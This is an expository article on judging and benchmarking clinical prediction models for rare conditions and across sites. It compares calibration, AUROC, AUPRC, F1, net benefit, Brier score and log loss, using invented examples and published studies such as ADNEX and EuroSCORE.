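# Calibration for Rare Conditions and Transport Across Sites: Judging and Benchmarking Clinical Prediction Models

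## Predicted risks, rare conditions and clinical sites

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and test results, and returns the probability that the patient has a particular condition or will develop it. This probability is the patient's predicted risk, and clinicians use it to decide whom to test or treat. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing such models by 2024. Most of the models are never used in patient care. Smits, van Kuijk and Wynants (2026), in *Improving Health Care with Clinical Prediction Models*, cite a survey in which no more than one in six developers reported any use of their model in medical practice. Still, the US government's health technology office, ASTP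 (2025), reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic record systems in 2024. Most hospitals checked models for accuracy, but fewer did so for all or most of the models they used.

### From patient data to a predicted risk

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists its nine predictors: the patient's age, the blood level of the marker CA125, six features of the tumour and its surroundings, such as diameter and the proportion of solid tissue, and whether the patient attends a specialist oncology centre. Unusually, the last predictor describes the place rather than the patient.

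Many models combine their predictors by logistic regression. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the general form, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + …

Here p is the predicted risk, the x's are the patient's measurements, and the b's are weights that the developers estimated from past patients. L is the log-odds of the event, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An L of 0 gives a risk of 50%, and an L of about −3.9 gives 2%. Lowering the constant b0 lowers every patient's predicted risk without changing how the patients rank. One example from Riley and colleagues is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight predictors, with weights estimated on 2,188 patients, of whom 135 died. A neural network or a random forest replaces the weighted sum with a more complex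 calculation, but the output is still a predicted risk.

ADNEX is a diagnostic model, because the tumour already is or is not malignant when the doctor runs the calculation. A prognostic model estimates the chance of a future event. For example, many family doctors use QRISK3 before prescribing cholesterol-lowering statins, to estimate the risk of a heart attack or other cardiovascular event in the coming years. In *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model*, the guideline known as TRIPOD, diagnosis concerns the patient's state at the moment of prediction, while prognosis concerns an event within a set period afterwards. This difference affects how a model can be checked. A pathologist can examine a removed tumour within days, but a ten-year prognosis takes ten years to check, and treatment in the meantime may prevent the predicted event.

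The arithmetic of evaluation is much the same for both, so one vocabulary will do. An event is a patient who has or develops the condition, and prevalence is the share of patients who have the event, whether the condition is present today or due in the future. (Epidemiologists usually keep a separate word, incidence, for new cases over time.)

### From a risk to an action

A clinician who must choose between acting and not acting needs a decision threshold: the predicted risk at or above which to operate, refer, prescribe or order another test. Wynants and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from the consequences of the decision and that no statistician can read it off the data. If H is the harm of acting on a patient who did not need it, and B is the benefit of acting on one who did, the threshold for a well-calibrated model is

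t = H / (H + B)

For ovarian surgery, the suggested value for the harm of an unnecessary operation (H) is 5, because about 5% of women with a benign tumour would suffer severe complications from the larger operation. The suggested benefit of treating a cancer (B) is 80, the difference between an assumed 95% risk of severe illness or death if the cancer goes undetected and a 15% risk if surgeons treat it. The threshold is H/(H + B) = 5/85, or about 6%, which means accepting 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer found. A lower threshold would be justified if a positive result led to a harmless scan instead of surgery. Long waiting lists would justify a higher one, because each false alarm would delay another patient's care.

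Prognostic thresholds work the same way. According to a summary by EBSCO, a medical information company, the 2026 US cholesterol guideline says that statins are reasonable at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 3% to under 5%, and that doctors should recommend them at 5% to under 10%. The guideline also changed the equations used to calculate that risk. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), the new equations give risks about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, and a 3% threshold on the new scale includes about as many US adults as 5% did on the old. A doctor who switched equations but kept the old 5% threshold would unintentionally offer statins to fewer people.

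In a hypothetical population of 100,000 patients, a rare condition with a prevalence of 2% affects 2,000. Clinicians follow Rule 1, which is to act when the predicted risk is at least 5%. By the formula above, this threshold means they are willing to act needlessly on up to 19 patients for each one who needs action.

| Rule 1 (invented numbers) | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 5% or more: act | 1,400 true positives | 9,800 false positives | 11,200 |
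| Risk under 5%: do not act | 600 false negatives | 88,200 true negatives | 88,800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the rule selects, which in the table is 1,400 of 2,000, or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the rule does not select, here 88,200 of 98,000, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of selected patients who have the event, here 1,400 of 11,200, or 12.5%. In this invented population, Rule 1 therefore leads to seven needless actions for every needed one, well below the nineteen that the clinicians said they would accept.

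The positive predictive value is low mainly because the condition is rare. Even with a specificity of 90%, 9,800 of the 98,000 people without the condition are false positives, far more than the 2,000 who have it. By contrast, a real study of ADNEX included 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, report 414 true positives and 164 false positives at a threshold of 10%. The positive predictive value was 72%, even though the specificity was only 64%, much worse than Rule 1's.

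All three proportions depend on both the model and the threshold. In Wynants and colleagues' data, raising ADNEX's threshold from 6% to 50% lowered its sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised its specificity from 61% to 90%. A sensitivity reported without its threshold is therefore incomplete. When events are rare, single-number summaries of the table, such as accuracy and F1, can favour the worse of two models.

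### Ranking patients and getting the number right

One can also judge the predicted risks directly, before choosing a threshold. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the event above patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also known as the c-statistic. Among all pairs of one patient with the event and one without, the AUROC is the share in which the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting as half. The invented population has 2,000 × 98,000 = 196 million such pairs. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the 894 women.

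Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% should have the event. Calibration can only be assessed across groups of patients, because we can observe whether a patient has the event but not the patient's risk.

A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX risk by 100. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer now gets a risk below 1% and advice against the surgery she needs. Dividing the risks in the invented population by 100 also leaves the AUROC unchanged, but no risk can then exceed 1%, so Rule 1 selects nobody and misses all 2,000 events. If the original risks added up to 2,000 expected events, the new ones add up to 20.

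A model can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing patients who will have the event from those who won't. Suppose a model gives each of the 100,000 invented patients a risk of exactly 2%, and 2% of them have the event. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it doesn't help in deciding whom to treat.

Real models are rarely off by a factor of 100, but smaller errors still change who gets treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million British patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.771. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Someone choosing by AUROC alone would have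 picked NICE Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men because of its overestimated risks.

Researchers report how well a model ranks patients by risk (discrimination) far more often than whether its predicted risks are accurate (calibration). Among 109 articles on regression-based models that Arshi and colleagues sampled, 80% gave some measure of discrimination, but only 28% gave any information on calibration.

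### Sites, and testing at home or away

A site is a hospital, clinic or health system with its own patients, equipment, coding and practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) draws on a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in 7 countries. Among the nine largest centres, patients' mean age ranged from 43 to 56 years, and 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Laboratories use different assay kits, and radiology departments use different scanners. Staff also record the same fact differently. In another ovarian study, the recorded share of patients using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, partly because clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted. Doctors also differ in when they order tests and start drugs, and every site changes over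 the years.

An evaluation may not reveal any of this, depending on where the test patients come from. Testing a model on the same patients used to fit it overestimates its performance the most. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how large the overestimate can be, using records of 20,207 trauma patients. A model built on all of them had an AUROC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each on its own sample, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high. The models had overfitted, meaning they had fitted chance patterns in their samples.

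Internal validation addresses that fault by estimating performance for new patients from the same source. For instance, the evaluator can repeatedly build the model on nine tenths of the data and test it on the remaining tenth. A random split of one hospital's records counts as internal validation, however large the hospital, because both parts share the same scanners and referral patterns.

External validation means applying the finished model, with its weights unchanged, to patients from another place, period or kind of care. Only external validation can show transportability, the degree to which performance holds at sites that supplied none of the training data. It can also reveal that predicted risks are too high or too low on average, an error that internal validation will almost always miss. As Van Calster and colleagues note in their 2019 paper on calibration, the average predicted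 risk matches the observed frequency more or less automatically when the test patients come from the same source as the training patients, but nothing guarantees this match when they come from elsewhere.

EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, a fairly rare event. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, at the start of the period, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the predicted risk was 2.7 times the actual rate. Over the same years the AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so checking only how well the model ranked patients would not have revealed the problem.

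Tests of this kind are still uncommon. Only 14 of the 109 articles that Arshi and colleagues examined included an external validation. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) reports a keyword search of the abstracts of papers on clinical prediction models. The search found that 13.9% of those from 2025 described an external validation, the highest share in any year since 2001.

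Clinical prediction models are harder to test when the condition is rare. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital that tests a model on 5,000 of its own patients has only about 100 events to judge it by. Anyone who evaluates a model for a rare condition, or designs a benchmark for such models, needs to check whether the predicted risks are right when events are rare and whether they stay right at another site.

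## Choosing a score when the condition is rare

Accuracy is the share of patients whom a rule classifies correctly. Rule 1, which calls for action at a predicted risk of 5% or more, classifies 89,600 of the 100,000 invented patients correctly, an accuracy of 89.6%. A clinic that never acted on anyone would have an accuracy of 98%, because it would be right about all 98,000 patients without the condition, but it would miss all 2,000 events.

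Rule 2 uses the same model with a higher threshold. Its sensitivity is 30% and its specificity is 99%, so it detects 600 events and leads to unnecessary action for 980 patients.

| Invented numbers, 2% prevalence | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Act on nobody | Act on everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events found | 1,400 | 600 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Needless actions | 9,800 | 980 | 0 | 98,000 |
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
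| Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 0.212 | 0.335 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Net benefit, 5% threshold | 0.0088 | 0.0055 | 0 | −0.0316 |
| Net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.0031 | 0.0049 | 0 | −0.0889 |

Rule 1 is better for clinicians with a decision threshold of 5%, even though Rule 2 has higher accuracy and a higher F1, the score many people use when accuracy fails on rare conditions. Compared with Rule 2, Rule 1 finds 800 more events and leads to 8,820 more needless actions, or about 11 for each extra event. These clinicians accept up to 19. Net benefit ranks the two rules correctly because it counts each needless action as 1/19 of a found event.

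### What accuracy and F1 assume about harm

Accuracy counts a missed event and a needless action as equally bad. That makes the harm H equal to the benefit B, so the threshold H/(H + B) is 50%, which almost no clinician would use for a rare and serious condition. Accuracy is still popular. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification reported accuracy. At the third, which specialises in health, AUROC was the most common score.

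Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, implies a different trade-off between missed events and needless actions. Sensitivity is calculated over the 2,000 events in the invented population and specificity over the 98,000 other patients, so each event counts as much as 49 patients without one. This weighting corresponds to a threshold of 2%, the prevalence. Balanced accuracy ranks Rule 1 first whatever threshold clinicians use. Rule 1 is better at 5%, but Rule 2 is better at 10%, where clinicians accept only nine needless actions per event.

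F1 combines positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, with sensitivity, which they call recall. It is their harmonic mean, and in counts it is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives do not appear. If another 100,000 healthy people joined the invented population and Rule 1 correctly left all of them alone, its F1 would stay at 0.212. This makes sense for a search engine, where nobody cares how many irrelevant documents stayed hidden. In a clinic, each true negative is a person spared a needless treatment. F1 also depends on which outcome one calls the event. If "no event" were the target, Rule 1's F1 would be 0.944.

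Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated risks the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of patients selected and the number of events. Selecting one more patient with risk p adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1, so F1 is highest when selection stops at p = F1/2.

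If the highest F1 the invented model can reach is 0.335, the best threshold for F1 is about 17%, which is equivalent to accepting roughly five needless actions per event. This threshold depends on how well the model separates patients, how common the condition is and who else is in the dataset, but not on the harm of the treatment or the danger of the disease. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 10% counts as positive if it is the highest in its batch. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 50%, the best threshold is about one third, so the same case counts as negative. They also proved that if a model gives every patient the same risk, calling everyone positive maximises F1.

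F1 also varies with prevalence, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At a second invented site, the prevalence is 10% and Rule 1 still has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Among 100,000 patients, it produces 7,000 true positives, 9,000 false positives and 3,000 false negatives, so F1 rises from 0.21 to 0.54. Differences in F1 between hospitals would therefore partly reflect differences in prevalence.

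### Net benefit and decision curves

The exchange rate in net benefit follows from the threshold. Acting on a patient with risk p brings an expected benefit of p·B and an expected harm of (1 − p)·H. At the decision threshold t the clinician is indifferent, so t·B = (1 − t)·H, and therefore H/B = t/(1 − t). A rule with TP true positives and FP false positives among n patients is worth TP·B − FP·H in total. Dividing by B and by n gives

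net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a 5% threshold, Rule 1 has a net benefit of 0.014 − 0.098/19, or 0.0088. In 100,000 patients, that is equivalent to finding 884 events with no needless actions, compared with 548 for Rule 2. False negatives count even though the formula has no term for them, because B is the difference between acting and not acting on a patient who has the event, and a patient whose event is missed does not get that benefit.

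The formula also implies that a rule is better than acting on nobody exactly when its positive predictive value exceeds the threshold. Rule 1 has a value of 12.5%, so it is worth using at a threshold of 5% or 10% and harmful at 15%.

Clinicians often disagree about the threshold, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with extra lines for acting on everybody and on nobody. At each threshold, the evaluator reclassifies the patients and changes the exchange rate to match. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, work through a hypothetical study of men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer, and the decision is whether to take a biopsy. They think no reasonable doctor or patient would require a risk above 20% before choosing a biopsy. A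 model with an AUROC of 0.79 has the highest net benefit at nearly all thresholds up to that limit, though biopsying every man is slightly better below about 2% to 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancer.

The lines for two fixed rules, like the invented ones, cross at the threshold where the number of extra false positives per extra event found equals the exchange rate. Rule 1 is better than Rule 2 below a threshold of about 8.3% and worse above it. Clinicians whose thresholds all lie between 3% and 7% can therefore choose Rule 1 without agreeing on a single threshold.

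Net benefit is hard to compare across sites because its maximum is the prevalence. Rule 1's net benefit rises from 0.0088 to 0.0653 at the site with 10% prevalence. A model can do more good there, but the increase is not evidence of a better model. Dividing by the prevalence gives standardised net benefit, which has a maximum of 1, but even this rises from 0.44 to 0.65. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same patients for both.

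Chance also affects the comparison. In a test on 5,000 of the invented patients, about 100 of them with the event, the 95% confidence interval for Rule 1's advantage over Rule 2 would run from roughly 0.001 to 0.006. Vickers and colleagues argue for choosing the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They accept that confidence intervals help in deciding whether more research is needed, and that question will often be open for rare conditions.

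### How low positive predictive value can fall

When an outcome is very rare, a model that seems good can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, as in suicide prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 53 studies, found AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.93 and specificities from 91% to 95%. At the prevalences in the studies' samples, positive predictive values were 6% to 17%. In low-prevalence populations the estimate was 0.1%, or one event for every thousand people flagged.

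The odds of the event among selected patients are the odds in the whole population multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The meta-analysis used a likelihood ratio of 10 for its estimate, which gives a positive predictive value of 17% at a prevalence of 2% and 0.1% at a prevalence of 0.01%. At 2% prevalence, a rule needs a likelihood ratio of 49 for half of the selected patients to have the event. With Rule 1's sensitivity of 70%, this would require a specificity of about 98.6%.

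In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2022) note that the risk of death from suicide is below 1% in most populations, and that the positive predictive value of many rules may be under 1% even in high-risk groups. They add that low prevalence causes a separate problem by leaving researchers with too few events to develop a model.

A model with a low positive predictive value can still be useful if that value exceeds the decision threshold. A value of 0.1% could justify a friendly phone call if one were willing to make 999 unneeded calls to reach one person at risk, but it could hardly justify admission to hospital.

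### Scores for the predicted risks themselves

All the scores so far turn each predicted risk into a yes or a no. The Brier score and log loss use the predicted risks directly, and lower values are better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the average, over all patients, of −ln(p) for those with the event and −ln(1 − p) for those without it.

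Both are proper: on average, no wrong set of probabilities can beat the true ones. For the Brier score this takes one line. If a patient's true risk is q and the model predicts p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from chance, and no model can remove it. The second is the penalty for error, which is zero only when p = q. Only the true risks therefore minimize the Brier score, which makes it strictly proper. The true risks also achieve the best value of a semi-proper score, such as AUROC or net benefit, but some wrong risks can achieve it too.

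If a model gives everyone the prevalence π as their risk, its Brier score is π(1 − π), which is 0.0196 at a prevalence of 2%. (The preprint of the ADNEX evaluation by Van Calster and colleagues prints 0.09 for a prevalence of 1%, but the formula gives 0.0099.) A Brier score of 0.02 for a rare condition is thus no achievement. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing by the constant forecast's score and subtracting the result from 1:

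scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

A constant forecast now scores 0. An invented model with a Brier score of 0.0180 at 2% prevalence would score about 0.08.

Even a flawless model can score low. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that if all true risks lie close to the average, perfectly correct predictions do little better than a constant prediction. The score depends on how the true risks are spread, which nobody can observe. In three populations that each have a prevalence of 50%, perfect predictions can have expected Brier scores of 0.25, about 0.16 and 0. Hoessly therefore recommends against comparing Brier scores between populations, even those with the same prevalence.

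Log loss penalizes severe underestimation of low risks much more than the Brier score does. If a patient's true risk is 5% and the model predicts 0.05%, the expected Brier score rises by only 5%, from 0.0475 to about 0.0500, while the expected log loss nearly doubles, from 0.199 to 0.381. Hoessly gives a related example with a true risk of 10%. Predicting 0% has a better expected Brier score than predicting 25% (0.100 against 0.1125), although most people would think it worse to call the event impossible. Log loss for the 0% prediction would be infinite if the event happened. When events are rare and large underestimates are dangerous, log loss is the more sensitive score, but a single confident mistake or coding error can dominate it.

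### Recalibrating ADNEX

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the *Lancet Digital Health* version of the ADNEX evaluation, reviews 32 performance measures against two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should have a clear focus, meaning that it either describes statistical performance alone or weighs the harms of wrong decisions correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, fourteen meet one, and only F1 meets neither. F1 is improper because a model with wrong risks can score better on F1 than the true risks. It lacks a clear focus because it leaves out true negatives, which introduces a judgement about harms that isn't based on any actual harms.

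A simulation in the preprint shows that improper scores can rate a distorted model above the true risks. Van Calster and colleagues generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people, with a prevalence of 30%, and compared the true risks with deliberately distorted ones at a decision threshold of 10%. One distorted model predicted fewer than half of the events that occurred, yet it scored better than the true risks on accuracy (0.71 against 0.41) and F1 (0.55 against 0.50). It did worse on the proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.212 against 0.177 and a net benefit of 0.161 against 0.231.

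The review makes an exception for thresholds equal to 50% or to the prevalence, at which some classification measures become semi-proper. This exception looks doubtful for F1. By the theorem of Lipton and colleagues, the relevant threshold for F1 is half the best F1. In the simulation on which the review bases the exception, that value was about 0.28, close to the prevalence of 0.30. For rare conditions the two can be far apart, as in the invented example, where they are 17% and 2%.

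Among the 894 women in the ADNEX data, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted. The evaluators recalibrated the model, which raised most of the predicted risks but left the ranking of the women unchanged.

| ADNEX in 894 women | Before | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.469 | 0.526 |
| Log loss, summed over patients (lower is better) | 370 | 337 |
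| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy, 10% threshold | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Balanced accuracy, 10% threshold | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| F1, 10% threshold | 0.818 | 0.756 |

(The preprint's table prints 377 for the second log loss, but its own log-likelihood of −337 shows that this is a misprint.)

After recalibration, every strictly proper score improved, while accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 fell. An evaluator choosing by accuracy or F1 would therefore have rejected the better-calibrated model. The reported sensitivities and specificities explain why the scores disagree. Recalibration raised more women's predicted risk above 10%, so the model found 13 more cancers and produced 105 more false positives. That is about eight false positives per extra cancer, just within the nine that a 10% threshold allows, so net benefit rose very slightly. Accuracy fell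 by ten percentage points because it counts a false positive as heavily as a missed cancer.

The evaluators tested the recalibration on the same women they had fitted it to, so log loss was bound to improve. The size of the fall in accuracy and F1 is more informative, because the correction did no harm to decisions. A few other improper measures improved, including sensitivity, which rises whenever a rule selects more patients with the event.

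### AUROC or the precision-recall curve

The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity across all thresholds. If a model cannot distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't, its AUPRC equals the prevalence, which is 0.02 in the invented population, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare conditions because it reflects the burden of false alarms. The suicide models had AUROCs of up to 0.93, and a hospital that knew only this would be startled by the number of false alarms. AUPRC also puts most of its weight on the highest predicted risks, which seems right if a team can follow up only a few patients.

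McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the idea that AUPRC is generally better when events are rare. Their first theorem writes the two areas in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / S(t)]

The averages are taken over thresholds t, each set at the predicted risk of one patient with the event. FPR(t) is the share of patients without the event whose predicted risk is above t, and S(t) is the share of all patients above t. The two averages differ only in the division by S(t) and in the prevalence, which is the same for every model on a given dataset. Rule 1 selects 11.2% of the invented patients and Rule 2 selects 1.58%, so dividing by S(t) makes a given change in the false positive rate count about seven times as much at Rule 2's threshold as at Rule 1's.

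The second theorem concerns neighbours in the ranking, where a patient without the event sits just above a patient with it. Swapping such a pair raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair lies, but raises AUPRC more when the pair's predicted risks are higher. This difference holds whether or not the event is rare. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter. For a dangerous disease with a cheap follow-up test, the most important mistakes are patients with the disease who receive low predicted risks, and AUPRC gives these mistakes the least weight.

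The third theorem concerns two groups of patients with different prevalences and a model that is calibrated in the lower-prevalence group. As the prevalence in that group approaches zero, the swap that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be within the higher-prevalence group. McDermott and colleagues present this as a problem of fairness between social groups, but the mathematics applies equally to sites. If a benchmark pools a referral centre with many events and community clinics with few, a developer who tunes a model to the pooled AUPRC gains most by reordering patients at the referral centre. The model may rank the clinics' patients less accurately as a result.

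McDermott and colleagues showed in simulations that this can happen. They created groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly selected small changes to a model's ranking. When they selected by AUPRC, the high-prevalence group improved more, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the AUROC of the low-prevalence group fell. When they selected by AUROC, both groups improved together. On four real datasets, the pattern was clearer where the groups' prevalences differed more, and the results were mixed where prevalences were similar. The danger is therefore greatest when pooled sites have very different prevalences.

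AUPRC is also hard to compare across sites because it depends on prevalence. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) found in simulations and a real case that when only the proportion of events changes, AUROC stays the same but AUPRC changes drastically, and no simple subtraction or rescaling removes the effect. They suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only part of the curve, when the top of the ranking is of interest. Van Calster and colleagues advise against partial AUROC as well, because a fixed minimum sensitivity can imply very different decision thresholds at different prevalences.

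McDermott and colleagues accept AUPRC where false positives are worse than missed events and fairness between groups is not a concern. Limited capacity is a weaker reason to use it than it seems, because AUPRC averages over many capacities that a team does not have. If a team can see 1,000 patients a month, the evaluator can instead count the events among the 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risks. Flores and colleagues show that, for a fixed capacity, this count ranks models in the same order as net benefit.

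AUROC doesn't measure usefulness either. The decision is which of the two invented rules to use, and AUROC can't help with that choice because both rules come from the same model and so have the same AUROC.

### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score is strictly proper, but it does not settle which model to use, as Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) showed in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They considered hypothetical cancer surgery patients, 20% of whom have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless and missing the cancer is very harmful, so sensitivity matters most. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and the other has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. The more specific test has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, even when each test result is assigned its correct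 probability of cancer. At a threshold of 5%, the more sensitive test has a much higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098.

The Brier score and net benefit also ranked two miscalibrated models in opposite orders. The model that underestimated risk had a better Brier score than the one that overestimated it (0.154 against 0.171), but a lower net benefit (0.148 against 0.158). The well-calibrated version did better than both on each measure. These results are consistent with the Brier score being proper. Properness guarantees that the true probabilities score best on average, but it doesn't guarantee any particular order for two models that are both wrong, and every real model is wrong to some extent. Assel and colleagues limit their objection to decisions about clinical use, and say they use Brier scores in the early stages of building models.

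Flores and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) accept the examples and trace the problem to how the Brier score weights decision thresholds. The score is proportional to the average loss from wrong decisions over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. If clinicians would act on a rare condition at thresholds between 2% and 10%, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds that none of them would use. Log loss also averages over all thresholds, but it weights them evenly on the log-odds scale, which puts more weight near 0 and 100%.

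Their remedy is to average over the plausible thresholds only, say from a to b. The evaluator moves every predicted risk below a up to a and every risk above b down to b, and does the same to the outcomes 0 and 1. Writing p* and y* for the results,

bounded Brier score = [mean of (y − p*)² − mean of (y − y*)²] / (b − a)

With a = 2% and b = 10%, a patient with the event and a predicted risk below 2% adds 1.88 to the sum over patients. A patient without the event and a predicted risk above 10% adds 0.12. A missed event therefore counts about 16 times as much as a false alarm, which is the correct ratio for a threshold of 6%, the midpoint of the range. In the ordinary Brier score, a confident error carries the same penalty in either direction.

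When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, the bounded Brier score ranked the tests and models much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did. They then used real data on breast cancer risk, where experts disagree about whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen at a risk of 1.66%, 3% or somewhere in between. Three ordinary models had a Brier score of 0.0263, and a fourth, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had a much worse score of 0.0415. But when the score was bounded to thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, the fourth model did better, scoring 0.000545 against 0.000662 for the others.

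The fourth model is the best for one decision but gives inaccurate risk estimates elsewhere, so a clinic with a different treatment and threshold should not use it. The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores errors that stay outside the range.

One could also average net benefit over the range. Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, found that net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score always pick the same model at any single threshold. However, only differences in the loss are comparable from one threshold to another. The two sides agree that the harms of the decision should set the weights, and they differ mainly over how to summarise a range.

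### When the prevalence is uncertain

Averaging over a bounded range of thresholds still assumes one prevalence. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (NeurIPS 2025), Flores, Smith and colleagues instead fix the relative harms and average over a range of prevalences. Experts name the lowest and highest prevalence they expect where clinicians will use the model. The method adjusts the predicted risks to each prevalence in that range, calculates a form of net benefit, and takes the average. This average is a version of log loss with clipped risks, so the evaluator needs only one calculation.

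The average weights prevalences evenly on the log-odds scale, because the prevalence of a disease can differ tenfold or more between populations. For a range from 0.5% to 8%, this puts half of the weight on prevalences below about 2%. Even weighting on the ordinary scale would put only a fifth of the weight there.

This method is attractive for a rare condition at many sites, but it assumes prevalence shift, meaning that patients with the condition look the same everywhere, and so do patients without it. Different scanners or referral rules would break that assumption. The method also scores the model as if its risks had been correctly adjusted to each site's prevalence, so a hospital that used them without that adjustment could do worse than the score suggests.

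The same paper uses eICU, a public intensive care database, to compare how a standard score for predicting death in hospital performs in different groups of patients. The AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white patients. Splitting log loss into discrimination and miscalibration also showed that the score better separated African American patients who died from those who survived. However, it was badly calibrated for them, while the loss from miscalibration was close to zero for white patients. Both parts are in the same units, so one can weigh them against each other, which is impossible with an AUROC and a separate calibration statistic. About 10% of patients died and African Americans made up about 10% of the data, so the researchers warn that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions about the full database.

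### Matching the score to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use a model at an agreed threshold | Net benefit, set against acting on everybody and on nobody |
| The same, when clinicians disagree about the threshold | A decision curve, or a bounded Brier score or log loss if one number is needed |
| Choosing a model for places with uncertain prevalence | Net benefit averaged over prevalences, if prevalence shift is plausible |
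| Filling a fixed number of places | Events among that number of highest-risk patients |
| Comparing versions of a model on the same patients | Log loss or Brier score |
| Describing how well a model ranks patients | AUROC |

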